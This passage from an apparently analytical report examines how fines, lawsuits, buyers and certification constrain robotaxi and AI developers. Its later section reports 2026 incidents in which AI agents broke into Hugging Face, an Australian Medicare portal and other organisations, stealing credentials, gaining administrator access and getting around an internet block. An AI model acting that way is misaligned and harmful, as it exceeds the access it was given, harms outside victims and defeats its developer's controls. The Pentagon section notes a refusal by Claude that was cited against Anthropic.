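| Cruise's operating losses since 2016 | more than $10 billion |

Mathews reports the settlement and the proposed state fine, *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian crash* reports the two federal fines, and Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports the losses. Even the state fine Cruise was trying to avoid could have been only $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024).

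The suspension had much larger effects. Earlier that day, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had told financial analysts about plans to expand Cruise. Vogt soon resigned, and GM replaced most of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 staff.

In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. GM (2024) cites growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and does not mention the crash. Barra told analysts that the business needed "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). GM expected its reorganisation to save more than $1 billion a year.

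GM's explanation is plausible, since Cruise's losses since 2016 were more than 20 times its revenue. But the crash made those problems worse, because Cruise stopped earning fares while it kept paying most of its staff, and Waymo could expand without its closest competitor. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* describes the market GM left as costly and "full of reputational pitfalls". After the suspension, Cruise seems to have been trying to recover instead of expanding, and GM stopped because of the cost of recovering.

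### A $243 million verdict against Tesla

Tesla sells cars with a driver-assistance system called Autopilot, which leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was using it in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. His car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

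In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese article based on a report by the American site Electrek. The total is at least 20 times what Cruise paid the woman its car dragged.

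Tesla may never have to pay all of the $243 million verdict. In November 2026, the company was still asking a federal appeals court to throw it out, arguing that McGee's reckless driving caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that Tesla misled him about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

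The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama support Tesla and want the court to cancel the award, or at least limit the punitive part to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million. A limit like that would also rule out the much larger multiples in Weil's proposal.

Business groups told the court that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that punitive damages encourage companies to make safer products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Tesla's behaviour does not yet show which side is right, because the company could still win its appeal. It has not given up on self-driving. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Elon Musk was defending the decision to stop making Tesla's Cybertruck pickup by pointing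 to the greater value of a new robotaxi.

If the victims are right that Tesla misled its customers, the company could reduce its liability by describing Autopilot more cautiously. That would be much cheaper than improving the software or delaying its release, but it would do less to slow a race. It might still prevent some crashes if drivers were more attentive as a result.

### Waymo's insurance claims

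Insurance data offer a way to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Waymo worked with Swiss Re, a reinsurer, to count third-party liability claims, in which someone asks a car's insurer to pay for damage or injury the car caused. These claims focus more closely on harm the car's side might have to pay for than police reports and company crash records do, because those can include accidents that were entirely another driver's fault.

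*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results of two studies. The first covered 3.8 million miles and compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers, adjusted by postcode. The second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and added a comparison with newer cars that have modern driver-assistance features, since an average human-driven car may be old and lack them.

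| Waymo compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Human drivers of the newest cars | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Waymo had about eight injury claims for every 100 that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. A separate study of 7.1 million miles, using police reports, found a smaller difference, with 55% fewer reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes involving injury.

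These results are encouraging, but Waymo took part in the insurance research and has an interest in the outcome. The 25.3 million miles are also too few to show much about deaths, which are rare even when humans drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, about eight times the distance in the second study.

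A company with so few claims should eventually pay lower premiums, but the savings may not matter much in a race. Suppose liability insurance for a human-driven taxi costs 10 cents a mile. A company with 90% fewer claims would then save $9 million a year over 100 million miles. GM expected to save more than 100 times as much by reorganising Cruise. Claims data could matter more than the savings when regulators and cities decide which companies to trust, because the data are harder to dismiss than a company's own safety statistics.

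### When losing a permit deters a company

The power to withdraw a permit seems to have affected these companies more than any other outside pressure. California suspended Cruise 22 days after its crash, while the jury verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash in that case. Insurers played no obvious part in Uber's or Cruise's retreat. Passengers had little chance to punish either company, because Uber's test cars had stopped carrying them months before its crash and Cruise's fleet was off the road within weeks of its own.

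A suspension also slows the company responsible, like the sanction in Han and colleagues' game. But somebody must be able and willing to impose it. Arizona did not require Uber to apply before testing, and its governor suspended the tests only after Uber had stopped them voluntarily. The NTSB later urged the state to require a safety plan from each company and to have experts assess it before granting a permit.

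The threat of withdrawing a permit after an accident works best when a careless company is likely to have an accident. In the invented example, the developer gains 17 by cutting its testing and loses only about 0.5 on average from a 1% chance of an accident that would put it out of the race. The chance would have to be about 35% before the threat outweighed the gain, as with an insurer's refusal of cover.

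Robotaxi companies can reach that level because their cars drive so many miles that a serious fault will probably show up. If an AI system's first visible failure might be a catastrophe, a regulator would need to inspect the system before release rather than wait for faults to show up in use.

### Did Waymo win what its rivals lost?

Waymo was preparing a driverless taxi service in Arizona when Uber closed its self-driving programme there, according to Associated Press' *Uber ends self-driving program in Arizona after fatal crash* (2018). Waymo was also expanding to new cities when GM gave up on Cruise, despite Cruise's head start in charging for rides in San Francisco.

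If an accident causes a company to lose its market to a more careful rival, the company loses far more than it pays in fines. Suppose Cruise's business was worth $10 billion to GM and the crash made losing it 10 percentage points more likely. The expected loss would be $1 billion, at least 70 times the settlement and fines together. A company that foresaw this would have a strong reason to test for longer, even if courts and regulators made it pay very little.

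However, Waymo had other advantages. Its technology was already far ahead of Uber's before the Arizona crash, and it raised $2.25 billion from outside investors in 2020, when Uber was trying to leave the business. It might have beaten both rivals even if neither had hit anyone. The market also remains open to Tesla, which is still pursuing robotaxis despite the verdict in Miami. The crashes probably helped Waymo most in San Francisco, where Cruise had been carrying paying passengers and had to stop.

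## Buyers: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and companies' purchasing rules

Robotaxi passengers had little chance to punish a careless company, but a large customer can set conditions, called procurement requirements, before it buys. These can reward a developer for taking care or make care more expensive. In 2026, the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, barred Anthropic from doing business with it after the company refused to lift two limits on military use of its AI.

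### What each side wanted

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits over their later dispute.

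In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

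Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. It said that removing the limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

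The department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. If so, the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who could rule them out. The department wanted the law to be the only limit, while Anthropic thought the law had not caught up with AI.

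Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, had a more practical objection. He told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. A commander could hardly wait for that in combat. On CNBC in November 2026, Michael also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those categories go well beyond the two limits the court describes.

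### A boycott larger than the contract

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Officials normally reserve that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

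Anthropic could easily have absorbed the loss of the contract if that had been the only penalty. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in the contract's full value of $200 million in little more than a day.

Hegseth's ban on other companies was a much bigger threat. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, which was paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the US Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute.

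The revenue figures are Anthropic's own forecasts, and the California court suspended the measures challenged there on 26 March, before their full effect could appear. Anthropic still says the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed the amount. Its revenue nevertheless rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and thezvi attributes its weak performance against rivals in that quarter mostly to the quality of its models. In November, investors bought its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so they evidently did not expect the exclusion to cripple it.

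### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws. It won in California in August and lost in September in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
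| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The department may exclude Anthropic from its supply chain |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin applied a law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government had suggested that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a military operation. It later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but it still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press.

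The government's conduct made this hard to believe. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Officials also kept discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

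The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department. The majority thought the 2018 law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In their view, the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by its contract. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

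The majority relied partly on two incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes them as Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms. Both look like weaker evidence in Lin's ruling. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to the operation.

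The courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that once the department had a model, the company could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down, so its two limits were only promises in a contract. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models. These findings are compatible, because Anthropic could not stop Claude during a mission but could train the next version to refuse more. The department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it, and Lin noted that the department never explained why those tests would miss such a change.

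Supporters of the department say a military buyer needs more certainty than this. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a serious argument for buying from someone else, but a much weaker one for barring a defence contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

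### The position in December 2026

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Contractors must certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in military work (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*). The decision does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, and Lin's ruling against the wider bans still stands. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to moving its classified work to other models.

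Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

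Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that companies that build Claude into products for the government face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins. Because the outcome is uncertain, a cautious contractor might drop Claude entirely instead of keeping separate systems for military and civilian work, although no ruling requires it to.

### What rivals did, and what the dispute did to the race

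Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department on the day of the ban. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI and the department claimed to have agreed on were "safety theater". In August, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

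Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract, so these suppliers have presumably accepted "any lawful use", though they may have kept some technical safeguards. Some of their employees, at OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Customers in Han and colleagues' game refuse a product when they discover that its developer has neglected safety, but the Pentagon refused one whose developer had kept a safeguard. The department would dispute this description, because a model that refuses an order in combat could get soldiers killed. But Anthropic's limits were meant to protect mostly third parties who took no part in the negotiations: Americans whose data the government might collect, and anyone an autonomous weapon might hit by mistake.

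A buyer like this makes it harder for courts to deter unsafe deployment. In the invented example from the first section, a developer gains 17 by cutting its testing, and liability deters it only if it expects to pay for the harm at least 34% of the time. If a customer worth 10 to the developer will buy only if the developer cuts its testing, the gain rises to 27 and the threshold rises to 54%.

Competition made Anthropic's refusal less useful to the people it was meant to protect. When one developer refuses a contract and another accepts it, the buyer still gets an AI system without the limits, and the first developer loses the revenue. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or force a company to supply it. Developers that agreed on such terms might need protection from antitrust law, as they would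 under Friedman's plan for sharing liability.

Anthropic's refusal hurt it less where the government found its models hard to replace. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's account of a CNBC report. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos in April, a month after its parent department called the company a risk. A developer with a better model can therefore refuse more of a buyer's demands. This gives even a cautious company a reason to race, since buyers have less reason to accept its limits if it falls behind.

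The dispute may also affect whether developers set new limits. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. A developer considering a new restriction on its government customers now has to weigh the risk of a boycott as well as the loss of a contract. The risk of a boycott depends partly on what the full D.C. Circuit decides.

### Whom purchasing conditions protect

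The "any lawful use" term is unusual because it removes a safeguard. Most of the department's other conditions require evidence of safety or security, as do those that companies set when they buy AI, though these conditions differ in whose safety they concern.

| Condition | What the supplier has to show or accept | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | It can handle secret work | The buyer |
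| Federal cloud security approval | It can protect sensitive but unclassified data | The buyer, and people whose data the government holds |
| Tests of each new model | The model behaves acceptably on realistic tasks | Mainly the buyer |
| "Any lawful use" | It sets no limits of its own on lawful use | The buyer, possibly at the expense of third parties |
| ISO 42001 certificate | It has procedures for managing AI | The buyer, and third parties if the procedures cover them |
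| Indemnity | It will pay if someone sues the buyer | The buyer, though it can make the developer pay for third-party harm |

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor certifying a company under it examines the company's procedures and does not declare any one model safe. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the insurer AIUC, relies more on tests like those insurers use to set prices.

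When a developer indemnifies its buyers, it can also protect third parties. Suppose a company's AI system copies a photographer's work, and the photographer successfully sues the company for $100,000. If the developer has indemnified the company, the developer pays that sum, so it has a reason to prevent copying even though the photographer never bought anything from it. But an indemnity only passes on claims that the victim can win against the buyer.

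A buyer's tests can also miss risks to third parties. Before the department uses a new version of Claude, testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. The tests are likely to reveal whether a model makes poor decisions about logistics, but they would reveal a danger to third parties only if the department chose to look for it. Anthropic has no say in that choice because it neither runs nor supervises the evaluation.

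### Can the market reward safety?

*AI Governance through Markets*, a 2025 paper by Tomei, Jain and Franklin, makes the general case for relying more on buyers and investors. They propose using insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investors' checks alongside regulation, with standard disclosures that would let buyers, insurers and investors see which developers carry more risk. They do not claim markets would be enough on their own.

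Askell and colleagues' two doubts about customers also apply here. Buyers cannot inspect an AI system for safety, and many of the people it harms are not customers. Better disclosure helps with the first problem but does not make buyers care about harm to other people.

The Pentagon dispute illustrates both problems. The department was about as well informed as a buyer can be, because it had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and could test each model itself. It still could not be sure what Claude would do. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The department therefore based its decision on whether it trusted the company. More information would not have settled the argument about autonomous weapons, because the department already knew about the possible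 harm to others and still wanted the limits removed. Anthropic had explained its concern, and Hegseth called it "understandable" before issuing his deadline.

The Pentagon is only one buyer, and not a typical one. A bank that buys a customer service agent wants it to obey the bank's rules and not insult anyone, so the bank's interests are closer to its customers'. But the bank has no particular reason to pay more for a model that is harder to use in a biological attack.

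### Certificates backed by legal protection

Certification could supply the missing information if buyers trust the certifier. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government license private bodies to certify developers of the most advanced AI. Developers that chose to join and met a higher standard of care could not be sued in tort when customers misused their systems. This protection is meant to give developers a reward that doesn't depend on customers.

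Ball would have these bodies certify companies rather than individual models. Developers change their models almost weekly, and rules written for one kind of model can miss the next. He notes that many legal thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from the later stages of training. Certifying the company would also cover systems it uses only internally, which customers cannot judge.

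Several of the safeguards he wants to encourage would mainly protect third parties. Developers would monitor for illicit requests, make it harder for users to get around a model's restrictions, and let the government test models for threats to national security before release. A certifier could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

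The legal protection partly solves the customer problem by giving developers a reason to want the certificate even if no buyer asks for it. But it also removes some of the liability that would otherwise make them careful. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the certifier notices when a developer cuts corners.

In the invented example, cutting testing gains the developer 17. With only 1,000 in assets, it expects to pay 10 in damages, so it comes out 7 ahead. If the harm would come from a user's misuse, a certified developer would owe nothing for it. If the certificate is also worth 8 because it blocks lawsuits over other misuse, losing it costs the developer 18 in all, the 10 in expected damages plus that 8.

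| Chance that the certifier notices the cut | Expected loss | Developer's profit from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| No certification scheme | 10 | 7 |
| 100% | 18 | −1 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 8 |

Cutting testing is unprofitable for the developer if the certifier always notices. If the certifier notices three times out of four, the cut is still profitable, but less so than with no certification scheme. If it notices less than about 56% of the time, the developer has more reason to cut testing than it would without the scheme, because its certificate usually protects it from the consequences.

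Ball wants several certifiers to compete, so that they try different methods and keep costs down. But competition could also reward certifiers for overlooking faults, since developers would choose who examines them. His proposal includes government oversight and safeguards against this. The overseer would have to judge whether a certifier was missing serious faults, which would be hard for rare catastrophes because there would be few failures to learn from.

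A buyer could strengthen the scheme by refusing to deal with any developer that has no certificate. If that refusal cost the developer in the example another 10, the developer would lose 28 when caught, and a certifier would only need to notice the cut 61% of the time to deter it. The buyer would not have to understand the developer's testing. But whenever the best developer lacked a certificate, the buyer would have to give up a model it wanted, mostly for other people's benefit.

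## The 2026 agent breaches: what they cost the developers

Buyers can punish a developer without proving anything in court, but they have little selfish reason to do so when someone else is harmed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Nobody died and the damage was limited, so these cases test what ordinary third-party harm costs a developer.

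### What the agents did

In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had loosened the models' safety restrictions for the test. The agents stole credentials and reached parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, according to a lawsuit described in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blame human error, because OpenAI may not have isolated the test properly. If the researchers are right, the breach looks more like ordinary carelessness, which negligence law already covers.

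An earlier breach, on 19 June, came to light later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Staff noticed the email the next day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

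After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its records and reported in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. By October, the company had said in its prospectus that four of its models had hacked into other people's systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. One of them gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information.

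Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems, but the Australian agency learned of its breach only because OpenAI told it, 83 days later. OpenAI had found the breach by reviewing billions of past agent runs. Both companies have acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify a victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

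A developer can weaken every outside penalty by not searching its records, because its neglect is then less likely to be discovered. It has more reason to do this if admitting neglect brings lawsuits and staying silent carries no penalty. Han and colleagues' race game instead assumes that neglect is discovered with a fixed probability that the careless team cannot change.

### What outsiders made them pay

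Hugging Face had the clearest claim for damages but chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to develop better defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Delangue later told CNN that the two companies were having good talks. He added that Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the desire for long lawsuits against the largest developers (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой*, 2026, in Russian).

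OpenAI takes in more than $100 million a day, based on the revenue press reports gave in August. Delangue's reluctance to sue is probably common too. A small company that works with the leading AI developers may lose more by fighting one of them than it could win in damages, so a developer can expect to pay less than the value of the harm it does to such a company.

A group that was not the direct victim sued instead. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled its agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve in the intended way (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". OpenAI will struggle to argue that the agents acted on their own,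 because a California law that took effect in January rules out that defence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

The weak point in LASST's case is showing that LASST itself was injured. It says it had to divert staff and money to explaining the breach to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, so the claim could succeed. But the unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction, not damages, so a win would put OpenAI under a court order to keep its agents out of other people's systems. LASST hopes such an order would force changes in how the whole industry develops agents. OpenAI could also lose ground in the race if the order made testing slower.

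On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than any plausible damages award.

The Australian case caused a lot of anger but led to no penalty. The government's inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), but the agent turned out to have broken no current law. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The prime minister called the breach minor, but the government now plans laws that could punish a similar one.

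Anthropic's breaches have led to no reported fines or damages. In the month it disclosed them, a court approved its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that the judge had allowed Anthropic to train models on the authors' books but not to keep pirated copies in a permanent library. The authors could show which books the company had copied, and they could sue as a group. Anthropic's agents entered only a few organisations, whose losses may have been too small to be worth a lawsuit. This fits the earlier comparison with chatbots, where copyright also led to firmer safeguards than injuries did.

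### What the developers chose to give up

OpenAI and Anthropic imposed larger costs on themselves. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release, Axios reported in August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after another agent got around a block on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. It then delayed the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns.

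Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Incident | Imposed from outside | Chosen by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | A request for $100 million of computing power and a lawsuit seeking an injunction | Two-week pause in some training, and a delay to the largest planned run |
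| OpenAI and Medicare, June | A government review, but no fine or charge | A search of past agent runs, and notice to the victim |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July | No reported fine or damages | External cyber tests halted, and riskier training paused |
| OpenAI's training incident, September | No reported fine or damages | Wider pause for its most capable models |

Neither company has said what its pauses cost, but Gan's model of the race gives a rough estimate. In that model, a lab that falls a month behind loses about 2.75% of what it has at stake, so two weeks would cost about 1.4%. For Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, that is roughly $20 billion, or 200 times what Hugging Face asked for.

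This is an upper estimate, since OpenAI paused only part of its work and Gan chose the value of a month's lead to fit his other assumptions. Even a tenth of it, $2 billion, would exceed the largest sum any court has made Anthropic pay.

"Chosen" here means only that no court or regulator ordered the pauses. OpenAI may have feared that another breach would bring a law or an injunction. It also had a commercial reason to stop, because a business will not trust an agent with its accounts if the agent ignores its developer's limits. This kind of harm can create both pressures, the threat of later penalties and the need for a reliable product, whether or not the victims are paid.

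The companies also control when these costs end. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept independent evaluators inside the company whether or not other labs do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. The race models predict this, because a lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

### Revenue rose anyway

The breaches did not stop OpenAI from growing. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $40 billion. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. This growth does not necessarily mean that customers did not care about the break-ins.

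The figures may be unreliable. They imply growth of about 75% in less than seven weeks, while Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in a whole quarter. The two reports may not have measured the same thing, and OpenAI has not confirmed the later one.

Even if both figures are accurate, they do not show how fast OpenAI would have grown without the breaches. If the breaches drove away 5% of the business it would otherwise have had in late September, revenue would have been running at $73.7 billion a year without them, instead of $70 billion. The $3.7 billion difference is 37 times what Hugging Face asked for, but nobody could detect it from the total alone.

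Other events affected demand at the same time, so neither company's sales figures show the effect of a breach alone. Besides the quality of Anthropic's models, thezvi links the company's slower third quarter to a strong new model from OpenAI and to problems over how one of Anthropic's models retains data. He also mentions claims that customers use AI less in summer. A better test would compare customers who had heard about the breaches with similar customers who had not, or renewal rates before and after each disclosure.

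Customers who did care had few alternatives. A company that left OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach might have moved to Anthropic and learned within days that Anthropic's models had done the same thing. If buyers think the leading developers are equally risky, market shares will not change, however worried the buyers are. Some contracts also run for a year or more, so a customer that decided to leave in August might still be paying in December.

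A worried customer can ask for better terms instead of leaving. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Buyers could respond to a breach in the same way. If a developer promises to pay for any damage its agents cause, its expected costs rise, which would make it more careful. Its revenue stays the same, so sales figures would not show the change.

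### Whose harm damages a reputation

Economists usually measure reputational losses through share prices. They estimate how much market value a company lost on the news of its misconduct, beyond any movement in the wider market, then subtract the fines, damages and other legal costs they expect it to pay. If a company worth $10 billion loses 3% of its value this way and is expected to pay $100 million in legal costs, its shareholders have lost $300 million, of which $200 million is the reputational loss.

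Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly used this method in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) to study 478 violations by listed American companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by 1% to 2% on average when allegations appeared. These losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so there was little sign that the companies had also lost customers.

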